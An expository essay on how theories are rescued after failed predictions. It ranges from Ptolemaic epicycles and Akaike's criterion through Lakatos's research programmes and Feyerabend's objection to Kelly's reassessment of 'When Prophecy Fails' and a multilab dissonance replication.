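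Astronomers described planetary orbits with circles until Johannes Kepler had Tycho's observations, which were accurate to about two arcminutes, a fifteenth of the Moon's width. Kepler could not find an equant for Mars that matched them to better than eight arcminutes, and in 1609 he replaced the circle with an ellipse. He abandoned the old scheme because of this small but precisely measured discrepancy, when the scheme was no more complicated than it had been in Ptolemy's day.

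People still repeat the story despite the evidence against it. According to an essay on the website Counterbalance, hardly a year passes without some physicist apologising in print for having too many epicycles. Gingerich was still lecturing against the story in 2017, in a talk called *The Greatest Myth in the History of Astronomy*. He thought astronomers were fond of it because a stack of epicycles resembles mathematics they use every day.

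### Circles that fit almost any path

That resemblance is exact. In 1960 the philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, set out what a planet could do if astronomers allowed it as many epicycles as they liked. He treated each position in the plane as a complex number, *x* + i*y*, so that one number carries both coordinates. A planet carried by *n* circles, each riding on the one before, then has the position

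*z*(*t*) = *a*₁exp(i*k*₁*t*) + *a*₂exp(i*k*₂*t*) + … + *a*ₙexp(i*k*ₙ*t*).

Each term is an arrow turning at a steady rate. When the arrows are laid end to end, the planet is at the tip of the last one. The size of *a* is the radius of the arrow's circle, the angle of *a* is the arrow's starting direction, and *k* is its turning speed, which is negative for clockwise motion.

If a circle of radius 3 carries an epicycle of radius 1 that turns at the same speed in the opposite direction, the planet follows the path *x* = 4 cos *t*, *y* = 2 sin *t*, which is an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. If the radii are equal, the planet moves back and forth along a straight line. Hanson also drew triangular and square orbits, to the disbelief of several historians and philosophers he knew.

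His proof covers any repeating path that is continuous and of finite length. If the circles turn at whole-number multiples of one basic rate, their sum is a Fourier series, which the French mathematician Joseph Fourier introduced in the early nineteenth century to break complicated variations into simple waves. For any such path, a standard theorem gives the radii and starting angles that make the series converge to it. A finite number of circles can therefore keep the planet within any chosen margin of error, however small, at all times. For a square orbit, enough circles make the wiggles along the sides narrower than the pencil line.

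Hanson did not mention Fourier. A reader's comment on Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 1* (2024) credits the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli with linking epicycles to Fourier series earlier, in 1874. The post calls the claim that Ptolemy practised Fourier analysis "Good math, bad history". Ptolemy did not keep adding terms until the fit was good enough. Gallavotti notes that one equant, translated into the formula, is equivalent to infinitely many epicycles, nearly all of them negligibly small. Kepler's ellipse, with its changing speed, also needs infinitely many.

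For this one case, the theorem settles Grünbaum's dispute with the bold version of the Duhem-Quine thesis. Someone who holds the core claim that planets move by combinations of uniform circles can always find a replacement assumption with real content, as long as the path is of the kind Hanson described. Carman (2010) concludes in *La refutabilidad del sistema de epiciclos y deferentes de Ptolomeo* that the bare claim that some system of circles fits each planet is irrefutable. If one combination fails, the astronomer can say that nobody has found the right one yet. The theory becomes refutable when astronomers add physical claims that limit which circles are allowed, such as the claim that the heavens contain no empty space.

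### The price of an extra circle

Fitting the real orbit is weak evidence for a scheme that could also have fitted a square one. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober showed how to make this objection quantitative. Philosophers had usually treated simplicity as an obscure metaphysical virtue. *Simplicity in Model Selection*, a chapter by the philosopher John Norton, describes the surprise when Forster and Sober pointed out that statisticians already had rules with simplicity built in.

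They relied on a criterion that the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised in the 1970s. To apply it, one adjusts a model until it fits the data as well as it can, and then calculates

score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters.

The likelihood is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, and the log-likelihood is its natural logarithm, so a closer fit means a higher number. The subtraction corrects for overfitting, which happens when a model with many adjustable parameters matches past data so closely that it predicts new data worse. All observations contain errors, and an adjustable parameter will partly fit those errors. On average, a parameter the model doesn't need raises the log-likelihood of the data used for fitting by a half and lowers that of new data by a half. The log-likelihood of the fitted data therefore overestimates that of new data by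 one unit per parameter.

An extra epicycle adds three parameters (a radius, a speed and a starting angle), so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 3 to be worth adding. Suppose an astronomer has 50 evenly timed positions of a planet, with errors of known size, and gets the results below. The log-likelihoods leave out a constant so that a perfect fit is 0.

| Circles | Adjustable parameters | Log-likelihood | Score |
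|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −400 | −403 |
| 2 | 6 | −85 | −91 |
| 3 | 9 | −46 | −55 |
| 4 | 12 | −44 | −56 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | −100 |

The second and third circles are well worth having. The fourth, which the astronomer added to absorb a small wobble that seemed to recur about once a year, improves the fit by 2 but adds a penalty of 3, so the model with three circles should predict better. In the extreme case in the last row, a model with fifty circles, whose evenly spaced speeds are fixed in advance, can exactly match any 50 evenly timed positions, errors included. Since its pattern then repeats, it predicts that the planet's fifty-first position will be the same as its first.

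Ptolemy's model does rather well by this criterion, which penalizes adjustable numbers rather than circles. Once he had moved the Earth off centre, the equant added no new adjustable number, because he always put it at the same distance on the other side. In Lyra's comparison, adding the equant cut the error for Mars from 15 degrees to half a degree. Rushkin found that Ptolemy could have improved the model further by having the centre divide the distance between the Earth and the equant in the ratio 5 to 3 instead of equally. This would not have added an adjustable number either, because the same ratio works for every planet.

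A penalty of 3 per circle is too low if the astronomer can search for the best speed. Akaike's reasoning assumes that the data can determine every parameter, but if a circle's true radius is zero, its speed has no effect on the predictions and the data can't determine it. Suppose that three circles are correct in the example above and the astronomer tries a fourth at each of the 47 other speeds that 50 observations can tell apart. Each of these useless circles has about a 1 in 20 chance of raising the log-likelihood by more than 3, so the best of the 47 will do so about nine times in ten.

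A good score also indicates accuracy only for new data of the same kind. Ptolemy's lunar model could have scored well on the Moon's directions and still been badly wrong about its distance. The score doesn't depend on whether astronomers proposed a circle before the observations or added it afterwards to remove a failure. Lakatos, who called some research programmes degenerating, thought that difference mattered a great deal.

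## When does rescuing a theory count against it?

A person can rescue a theory by weakening it. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes considers the claim that all bread is nourishing. When bread from one region of France turns out to be poisonous, a believer can say that all bread is nourishing except bread from that region. The new claim fits every known fact, but it rules out fewer possible observations, so philosophers say it has less empirical content.

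The philosopher Karl Popper wanted scientists never to rescue a theory with ad hoc assumptions. He thought a theory was scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his objection to people who escape a refutation by "introducing ad hoc some auxiliary assumption". Popper knew that logic alone cannot force anyone to blame the core of a theory (the Duhem-Quine thesis), so he wanted a rule of conduct to do it. Without one, he warned, "Every system becomes defensible". The rule still allowed rescues that add content. When Le Verrier defended Newton's theory by proposing a planet beyond Uranus, he made a claim that telescope observations could contradict.

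### Theories that were "born refuted"

Popper also held that scientists should generally treat a well-tested refutation as final. Lakatos (1968) objected in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that following this rule would have made scientists abandon the best theories almost as soon as they appeared, because "all theories are born refuted".

Copernicus's theory of 1543 is a clear example. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against more distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Astronomers could not detect it. Copernicus's defenders said that the stars were too far away for anyone to see the shift, and nobody could check this for nearly three centuries. In 1838, long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves, Bessel measured the shift for one star, at about a third of an arcsecond. Tycho Brahe's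 observations, the best before the telescope, would have had to be almost 400 times as accurate to show it.

In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) added that Newton's theory could not properly explain the Moon's motion when Newton published it, and that the physicist Walter Kaufmann reported results against Einstein's relativity in the year it appeared. Popper had conceded in 1940 that some stubbornness is useful, because people who give up a theory too soon never find out how strong it is.

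If every theory has failures, a failure can't by itself show which theories are bad. Lakatos concluded that scientists should give up a theory only when they have a better one, and he proposed judging theories by how their defenders respond to failures over time.

### Research programmes

Lakatos assessed whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core. The auxiliary assumptions form a "protective belt" around the core, and scientists adjust or replace them when a prediction fails. Lakatos calls the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is a rough plan for improving the belt, which scientists often have before a prediction fails.

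Newton's work shows how such a plan works in practice. He first worked out the motion of a single planet, treated as a point, around a fixed Sun. His third law ruled this out, because the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with solid balls, made the balls spin and wobble, and let the planets pull on one another. The mathematics of the solid balls held him up for years. New observations did not prompt most of these changes. Newton knew that each version was false and roughly what he would have to change next, so he was not inventing excuses for failures as they arose.

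A programme is progressive if it meets two conditions:

- Each new version must have more empirical content than the one before it, so that it predicts something new.
- Some of those new predictions must come true.

Lakatos requires a theory to make new predictions at every step, but requires those predictions to succeed only "intermittently". He calls the move from one version to the next a problem-shift, and writes that "if the problem-shift is not progressive, we call it degenerating". A programme can therefore degenerate either by predicting nothing new or by making new predictions that keep failing.

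Lakatos illustrated this with an invented story. A planet strays from its predicted path, so a Newtonian proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on it. When no telescope can find the small planet, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds nothing, he questions the theory behind its instruments. Each suggestion can be tested and adds content. Lakatos calls the episode an outstanding success, but it is a success only if a test eventually finds something. Otherwise it would closely resemble the search for Vulcan.

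Neptune met both of Lakatos's conditions. Vulcan met only the first, because astronomers could look for it but did not find it. That failure alone didn't make the Newtonian programme degenerating, because Neptune was a recent success. If astronomers had spent the next century proposing one unseen body after another without finding any, the programme would have been degenerating.

### Halley's comet, Prout's hypothesis and Marxism

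Lakatos's favourite example of a successful prediction was the return of Halley's comet. When Newton published his theory, many people thought comets were warnings from God, and Kepler had thought they travelled in straight lines. Newton's theory allowed some comets to move in ellipses and come back. According to Lakatos, Edmond Halley calculated from a short stretch of one comet's path that it would return in 72 years, and worked out "to the minute" when it would appear.

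Lakatos embellished the story of Halley's comet. Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed nearly the same path, concluded that they were one comet, and expected it back around the end of 1758. It reappeared that December and passed closest to the Sun in March 1759. Shortly before its return, Alexis Clairaut calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and his date was off by about a month. The case still supports Lakatos, because neither rival view of comets gave any reason to expect this one at that time.

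Prout's hypothesis, that atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, did much less well for about a century. When he proposed it in 1815, he knew that many measured weights disagreed, and he blamed impure samples. His supporters tried to purify the elements and overturned one accepted view about purification after another. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas put chlorine's atomic weight at 35.5 and concluded in 1860 that the hypothesis had no foundation. The Swiss chemist Jean-Charles de Marignac replied that Stas's experiments were exact, but that the available methods might still be at fault. In 1886 the English chemist William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. He proposed new ways of separating the components, but his theories of separation proved false.

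Crookes was right about the averages. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy developed the idea that atoms can behave identically in chemical reactions and still differ in weight. About three-quarters of the atoms in ordinary chlorine have a weight close to 35 and the rest close to 37, so the average is about 35.5. The faulty auxiliary assumption was that chemical methods can always separate two pure elements, which chemists had hardly noticed they were assuming.

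Lakatos is generous in saying that there was never any reason to eliminate Prout's programme. He admits that the crucial step was a by-product of a different line of research, and that Prout's supporters never tried to separate the atoms by physical means, such as powerful centrifuges. Prout's exact claim also failed, since the two kinds of chlorine atom weigh about 34.7 and 36.7 times as much as a hydrogen atom.

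In an essay in the posthumous collection *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), Lakatos also concedes that Prout never formulated the programme that bears his name. Historians disliked this way of tidying up the past, especially his suggestion that an author could tell the rational version in the text and put what really happened in the footnotes. Schindler argues in *Beyond footnotes* that Lakatos's views on the use of history were more reasonable than their reputation suggests. Even so, Lakatos's version of Prout's story is better evidence of how a programme could recover than of what nineteenth-century chemists thought they were doing.

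Lakatos's main example of degeneration was Marxism. It had predicted that workers would become poorer in absolute terms, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and that socialist countries would have no revolutions and no conflicts of interest with one another. All of these predictions failed. Marxists explained rising living standards with a theory of imperialism, and they also found explanations for the revolution in industrially backward Russia, the risings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956, and the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China. He complained that they had "cooked up" these auxiliary assumptions after the event to protect the theory.

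But Le Verrier also proposed Neptune after the event, to protect Newton's theory. Lakatos's own standard is whether the new assumptions predicted anything further and whether it came true. He said that Marxism had never successfully predicted a striking new fact, but in a twenty-minute talk he did not examine the explanations one by one. The theory of imperialism, for example, might have had testable consequences of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lakatos wanted a standard that would place Soviet Marxism outside science. He had been a Stalinist official in Hungary before the regime imprisoned him. His motive and history are reasons to check his verdict, but they don't show that it was wrong.

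### Does a prediction have to be about an unknown fact?

At first Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if nobody yet knew the fact it concerned. The awkward result was that general relativity would have earned no credit in 1915 for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about since 1859.

In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact can also count as novel if nobody devised the theory's core to explain it. Lakatos accepted this change in a paper he and Zahar wrote on Copernicus. They credited Copernicus with explaining why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. People had known about this motion since antiquity, and Ptolemy had fitted his epicycles to it, but it follows from a moving Earth without any special adjustment. Barnes cites Eric Scerri and John Worrall for the view that Copernicus's theory predicted the backward motion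 in this sense.

In 1974 the philosopher Alan Musgrave suggested a different test, by which a fact is novel if no other theory explains it. Barnes rejects Lakatos's original test because he thinks it absurd that a fact's support for a theory should depend on when the fact was discovered. He also rejects Musgrave's, because he thinks it simply obvious that a fact supports a theory more strongly when no plausible rival explains it. He finds Zahar's version plausible but not obvious.

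Zahar's test is hard to apply even to Mercury, because Einstein had checked an earlier draft of his theory against the planet's motion. But the final theory contained no adjustable number he could have set to produce 43 arcseconds, so if it had been wrong, it would probably have given the wrong figure.

### Why the order of theory and fact might matter

In 1819 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a competition with an essay arguing that light is a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, pointed out that the theory had a consequence that seemed absurd, a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. François Arago tested this and found the spot. The English philosopher William Whewell took successes of this kind as a sign that a theory about invisible things deserved belief. John Stuart Mill replied that a fact doesn't support a theory more strongly just because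 someone predicted it.

Mill's side has a strong argument. How well the evidence supports a theory should depend only on the theory and the evidence. It seems odd that scientists should also need to know what the theory's inventor had read or intended, which they often can't find out.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher shows what Mill's argument leaves out. One person watches 99 tosses of a fair coin, then recites the results and predicts heads on the next toss. Another person predicts all 100 results in advance, also ending with heads, and the first 99 are correct. Both have now given the same list of 100 results, and the first 99 match the tosses.

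Suppose each person initially had a one-in-a-million chance of being able to foresee coin tosses. The chance of getting 99 right by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person almost certainly has the ability, and the hundredth toss will almost certainly be heads. The first person would have recited the 99 results correctly with or without the ability, so their chance of having it is still one in a million, and their forecast for the last toss is no better than a guess.

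If a defender chooses an auxiliary assumption after seeing a result, the assumption will fit that result whether the theory's core is true or false, so the fit is no evidence for the core. The fifty-circle model of a planet's path in the previous section fitted fifty observations for the same reason. If the assumption also has a consequence that the defender did not use in choosing it, that consequence might turn out to be false, so if it turns out to be true, that is evidence for the core.

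The date of a discovery matters only as a clue to whether the theory could have failed, and it is sometimes a poor clue. Barnes borrows an example from Mayo in which someone calculates the average test score of a class. The claim about the average is built entirely from the scores, yet they fully support it because the calculation reliably gives the right answer.

Lakatos cared a lot about whether a theory predicted a fact before it was observed or explained it afterwards, and he didn't always judge this correctly. He wrote that Copernicans predicted the phases of Venus, while the followers of Tycho Brahe could explain them only afterwards. But Tycho's system, in which the planets go around the Sun and the Sun goes around the Earth, gives Venus the same phases, and Tycho published it more than twenty years before Galileo observed them.

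### Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected to this standard in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). Lakatos allows a programme time to develop, and one that seems to be degenerating may recover. Scientists therefore cannot use the standard to decide what to do unless it sets a time limit. But a time limit could end good theories too early, which was Lakatos's own complaint against Popper. As Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Without a limit, he thought, the standard was only a "verbal ornament".

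The century in which Prout's hypothesis seemed to fail supports him, and so does a later case. In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by Lakatos, argued that the programme explaining differences in average IQ between groups by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported very large rises in IQ between generations in fourteen countries. Heredity could not explain these rises, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that this put the environmental programme in the lead.

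Lakatos replied that he was assessing programmes, not telling scientists which to work on. In his view, a person may stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they do not deny its poor record. He wrote that taking a risk can be rational, but "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". He also said that journal editors should refuse papers that merely restate such a programme or absorb contrary evidence through ad hoc changes. Foundations, he said, should refuse to fund the programme.

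The last part of this reply brings the problem back. If editors and funders act on the assessment, they may cut off a programme that would have recovered. If nobody acts on it, Feyerabend can say that it forbids nothing. In *Against Method* (1975), dedicated to Lakatos as a "Fellow-Anarchist", he compared this second case to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest them. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds no developed answer in Lakatos's letters and considers the problem still open.

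The Prout case is less damaging to Lakatos than it first appears. The solution came from research on radioactivity, so strict editors in the 1870s would probably not have delayed it much by rejecting papers by Prout's defenders. Banning work that assumed a moving Earth because nobody had found parallax would have done far more harm. But Lakatos would not have supported such a ban, since the Copernican programme was making successful predictions in the meantime.

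### How much of the standard survives?

Feyerabend's objection shows that the standard can't serve as a rule for when to quit, but a programme's poor record can still be a reason to trust it less, spend less on it or look harder at its rivals. Similarly, under Strevens's formula, a series of different rescues gradually makes the core improbable, but no single rescue marks the point at which people must abandon it.

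Lakatos thought that a few dramatic predictions are enough to tip the balance, but he gave no way to weigh one success, such as predicting the return of Halley's comet, against five failures. He left such cases to the common sense of scientists, whom he compared to a jury, and accepted that they might disagree even about whether a fact was novel. The American psychologist Paul Meehl later tried to make such comparisons more exact.

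It can also be unclear what belongs to the core. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, agrees with Musgrave that Newtonians did not all decide to treat their core as irrefutable. For example, Bessel had doubts about gravity, and Hall altered the exponent in its law. Allan suggests that astronomers usually kept the inverse-square law because it made geometrical sense for a force that spreads out from a point over ever larger spheres. Lakatos's two conditions do not depend on why scientists keep the core, so this correction does little to weaken them.

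A more serious difficulty is that Lakatos thought historians could often identify a programme's content only in hindsight. A defender could therefore claim, after a prediction fails, that it was never central. To prevent this, someone has to write down the core and its predictions before the results are known.

A theory can also predict well without being true. Lakatos complained that Popper gave no reason to think that theories which pass severe tests are closer to the truth, and asked him for a "whiff" of inductivism, an assumption that such success is a sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Lakatos needs the same assumption. Maher's coin example supports the assumption when chance success would be very unlikely, but even then the theory may be only approximately right, as Newton's was.

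The distinction between kinds of rescue still holds despite these objections. A rescue that removes a failure by making the theory claim less doesn't support the theory, while one that adds a testable claim puts the theory at risk and supports it if the claim comes true. People can tell the two apart by checking what the changed theory implies beyond the facts that prompted the change. They can do this without setting a time limit, and often without knowing how the theory's inventor thought.

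Lakatos meant his standard to apply only to theories. He said in his radio talk that a theory's scientific value does not depend on the mind that creates or understands it, and that blind commitment even to a good theory is an intellectual crime. Someone who defends a degenerating programme may be hoping to revive it or may be unable to bear having been wrong, and the programme's record of predictions would be the same either way.

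## Do people believe harder after a failed prediction?

After a failed prediction, a person may believe the theory more strongly, believe it less but keep it, or give it up. Strevens's formula can justify keeping a theory's core after a failure, but it can't justify becoming more confident in that core.

The idea that people do become surer owes much of its fame to a 1956 book about a flying-saucer group near Chicago.

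### The flood that did not come

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago suburb of Oak Park, believed that beings in space sent her messages by moving her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Charles sent press releases, and a Chicago newspaper ran a story, which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter noticed. They and several paid observers pretended to believe and joined the group.

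*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that events had confirmed the three psychologists' own prediction. They had expected deeply committed believers, with other believers around them, to keep their faith after the failure and try harder to convert people. By the psychologists' account, the group had made little effort to recruit before December and had turned most reporters away. On the night the saucers were due, Martin repeatedly sent her followers outside to meet them, but none came. Early on 21 December she wrote down a new message, which said that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members then telephoned the newspapers themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, in the hope that the saucers would come late. The book describes the faith of Martin and the Laugheads after these events as "firm, unshaken and lasting".

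The Christmas message was a rescue that kept the core belief, that Martin heard from beings in space, but dropped the assumption that the flood would come whatever the group did. It was very nearly ad hoc, since its only support was the absence of a flood. The one new expectation that came with it, a landing on Christmas Eve, also failed.

Festinger explained such behaviour with the theory of cognitive dissonance, set out in a 1957 book. According to The New Yorker, he had been struck by rumours that spread after a 1934 earthquake. People who had felt the shock but escaped harm believed predictions of further disasters, which justified their existing fear. Festinger proposed that contradictory thoughts cause discomfort, which people may try to relieve by changing their minds, rejecting the unwelcome information or looking for people who agree with them.

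A follower of Martin who had lost his job over the prophecy couldn't undo that loss or deny that the flood hadn't come. He could add a belief that made sense of both, such as the Christmas message, and he could win converts, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. The theory therefore implies that recruiting should increase after the failure, so testing it requires knowing how much the group had recruited before.

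### What Festinger's papers contain

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar trained as a political scientist, disputes almost every part of this account in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025). He compared *When Prophecy Fails* with magazines of the time, Martin's later writings and Festinger's newly unsealed papers at the University of Michigan.

He found that the group had been recruiting since the spring. In April 1954 Martin wrote down a message telling her to "go tell the world" about her contact with space. She sent copies of her messages to anyone who seemed interested, and Lillian Laughead later helped. The magazine *Roundhouse* printed Charles Laughead's first letter in September and a sequel in October, although the psychologists wrote that none of the more than fifty people who received the first letter had published it. That letter announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings.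 Martin's efforts to convert local schoolchildren brought complaints from parents and, she believed, harassment by the police.

Some of Kelly's other evidence dates from the last few days before the predicted flood and is harder to interpret. On 18 December Riecken noted that newspaper publicity had "led to a great deal of proselytizing". The saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so the authors could count this as a response to disappointment. Kelly objects that they moved the dividing line to suit their theory, and he gives a good example. In early December Martin and another follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, yet the authors described recruiting in that period as minimal. When Martin spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December, they presented it as typical of the group's new energy.

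The group did change how it treated reporters, refusing most interviews before the date and seeking them afterwards. Kelly suggests that members had been busy preparing to leave the planet, learning a password and removing all metal from their clothes, and later wanted to answer the newspapers that were mocking them. Nobody can now tell whether this or dissonance is the better explanation, but a few days of telephoning newspapers is much less than the surge of recruiting that made the book famous.

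The psychologists also influenced the group they were observing. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was a favourite son of God. In early December, Riecken noted that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message. An observer, Liz Williams, told the group she had dreamed of a luminous man rescuing her from a flood, and Martin took the arrival of Williams and another observer as independent confirmation of her own beliefs.

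Riecken influenced events most on the night the prophecy failed. When Martin produced a first message to explain the saucers' absence, Riecken mocked it and walked out, and Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken told Laughead that he was losing faith and asked for help. Laughead gave the answer that readers of the book remember best: "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe." He said that he had given up almost everything and burned every bridge, which sounds like an admission of sunk-cost belief. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began writing what became the Christmas message. Riecken himself wrote that he had "precipitated" the scene.

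Laughead may have been sincere, but he was comforting a man whom the group revered and who had just begged him for reassurance. His speech is therefore poor evidence of what he would have thought if Riecken had not been there. Martin's message is poor evidence too, because without Riecken's mockery and sudden return to faith, she might have kept her first explanation or found none that satisfied her.

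### Did Martin give up her theory?

The group broke up within weeks. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Charles Laughead said that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know when a cataclysm would come. She later taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra. They compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the prophecy and no mention of the Christmas message. In February 1955 Lillian Laughead published an article on alien footprints that mentioned neither the prophecy nor the message.

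Martin said that she had never expected a physical rescue, although on the night she had sent people into the garden to meet one. Kelly calls her statement a recantation, which is a little strong, because Martin did not say that she had been wrong.

Some scholars think Kelly claims too much. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, accepts that the study had ethical problems but finds Kelly's focus on recruiting narrow. He thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO beliefs deepened after the failure. All three went on to study messages from aliens in Latin America. Gulyas also doubts that flaws in this one study seriously weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. Long before Kelly's article, *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) criticized scholars for judging Festinger only by whether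 believers tried to convert others.

Kelly replies to the point about UFOs that the psychologists themselves set a stricter standard. They also used the example of the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in 1844. The psychologists thought that his failure to return counted against the Millerites' own claims, not against Christianity. By the same standard, continued belief in flying saucers doesn't show that Martin's prophecy survived.

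Much of this disagreement is about which of Martin's beliefs was the core one. She gave up the prophecy of a flood on 21 December, but believed for the rest of her life that she was in contact with beings in space. Melton's 1985 article *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* opens with a message from that year by "Mrs. Keech", the book's pseudonym for Martin, warning that "floods shall be as raging torrents". Thirty years after the failure she was still prophesying floods, apparently without a date. This weakened her theory but rescued it, because no particular day could count against it.

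Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors knew it. His evidence against the claim of increased recruiting is strong. His evidence about belief is less complete, since he accepts that members held on to the Christmas message for some days. While in hiding after Christmas, Martin still insisted that aliens had mingled with the crowd on Christmas Eve, though a younger follower in the same house admitted to feeling let down. The psychologists blamed the group's collapse on outside pressure. The group did face a lot of it, as the police were threatening Martin and relatives of Charles Laughead had questioned his sanity in court. Kelly's best answer is that Martin never tried to revive the prophecy once she was safe among new followers who would probably have accepted it.

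Even if the psychologists' account is accurate, *When Prophecy Fails* could not show that belief had grown stronger, because they did not measure how sure each member was before and after the prediction failed. In the 1956 book, they counted 33 people at the meetings in Michigan, of whom only eight were heavily committed. A year later, Festinger described the same people as a group of 25 to 30 who "believed completely" in the messages.

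### Other failed prophecies

Researchers who looked for the same pattern in other groups mostly failed to find it. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported in 1962 on a Pentecostal group whose members had spent six weeks in underground shelters awaiting a nuclear disaster. When they came out, they still held to their faith and explained the episode as a test from God, but they did not try to convert outsiders. Kelly cites the case as a failure of both belief and recruiting, although Hardyck and Braden reported that the members kept believing.

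Robert Balch and colleagues (1983) studied a Baha'i sect that had also predicted a catastrophe. When it didn't happen, the sect lost members, and those who stayed were less convinced and less enthusiastic. The Jehovah's Witnesses are the most useful case because they have set several dates for the end of the world, so researchers can study the same movement after more than one failure. Joseph Zygmunt (1970) found that the Witnesses recruited less after their predictions failed, and Richard Singelenberg (1989) found the same among Dutch Witnesses after a prophecy for 1975 failed. The movement survived each time but was less energetic for a while.

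None of these studies found the rise in recruiting that Festinger's theory predicts. Many scholars of religion still accepted that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Melton wrote that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails", because members reinterpret the predicted event as a spiritual one that did occur. Reviewing the evidence in 1999, Lorne Dawson warned against relying on Martin's group, since so many of its members were secretly researchers, but he agreed that many groups survive.

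In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that both reviews suffer from survivorship bias. Scholars tend to study groups that still exist, because a group that broke up in a few weeks leaves little behind. Suppose that 100 groups see a prophecy fail, and 80 of them collapse. If a researcher later finds all 20 survivors but only 20 of the collapsed groups, the researcher will conclude that half of such groups survive, when only one in five did.

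Kelly also checked the cases. Melton offered five examples of survival, but two of the groups had disintegrated immediately, one had lost a great many members, and nobody could find out what happened to another. Dawson counted a Canadian group called the Institute of Applied Metaphysics as a survivor, although according to his own source it no longer existed. Both men also listed Martin's group as a survivor.

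These corrections make it look less common for groups to survive a failed prophecy, but they don't establish how often it happens. They also don't show that failed prophecies cause groups to collapse. Small UFO clubs of the 1950s often lasted only a few months without predicting anything, so Martin's group might have broken up by the summer anyway. To measure the effect of the failure, a researcher would need to compare groups like Martin's with similar groups that made no prediction.

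A group's survival is also a poor guide to how strongly its members believe. Suppose that in a group of ten, five members are 90% sure of the prophecy and five are 50% sure, for an average of 70%. After the failure, everyone becomes 10 points less sure and the five doubters leave. The remaining five are each 80% sure, so the group's average has risen. An observer could easily conclude that failure had strengthened belief, even though every member had lost confidence. Something like this may have happened in Martin's group, where several of the less committed members drifted away before the final deadline.

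### Testing dissonance in the laboratory

Psychologists have mostly studied dissonance in students rather than in believers whose predictions failed. In the best-known type of experiment, called induced compliance, a person acts against their own opinion and the experimenter checks whether the opinion changes. In the most common version, students write an essay in favour of a policy they dislike, such as higher tuition fees. Some are told to write it, and others are first reminded that they can refuse. Students who agreed freely can't blame the experimenter for the contradiction, so dissonance theory predicts that they will feel more discomfort than the others and relieve it by warming to the policy.

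In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper reported a very large effect of this kind in an experiment with three groups of ten students. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with improvements. They recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and journal reviewers approved the design and main analyses before anyone collected data.

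Most participants rated the policy online at least a week in advance. In the laboratory, participants read that a university committee was considering the policy and wanted arguments. The experimenter reminded one group that taking part was voluntary, then asked them to write arguments for the policy. A second group was simply told to write the same kind of arguments. A third group, also reminded that they could refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to look into, which did not contradict anyone's opinion. Everyone then rated the policy again. The researchers excluded some people, including those who had guessed the purpose of the study, and analysed the ratings of about 3,800.

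| Average on a scale from 1 to 9 | Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | Argued for the policy, told to write | Wrote on other topics, reminded they could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy beforehand | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the policy afterwards | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change among people who gave both ratings | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

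People felt freer to refuse after the reminder, but it made no difference to their opinions. People who wrote in favour of the policy moved about half a point further towards it than people who wrote on other topics.

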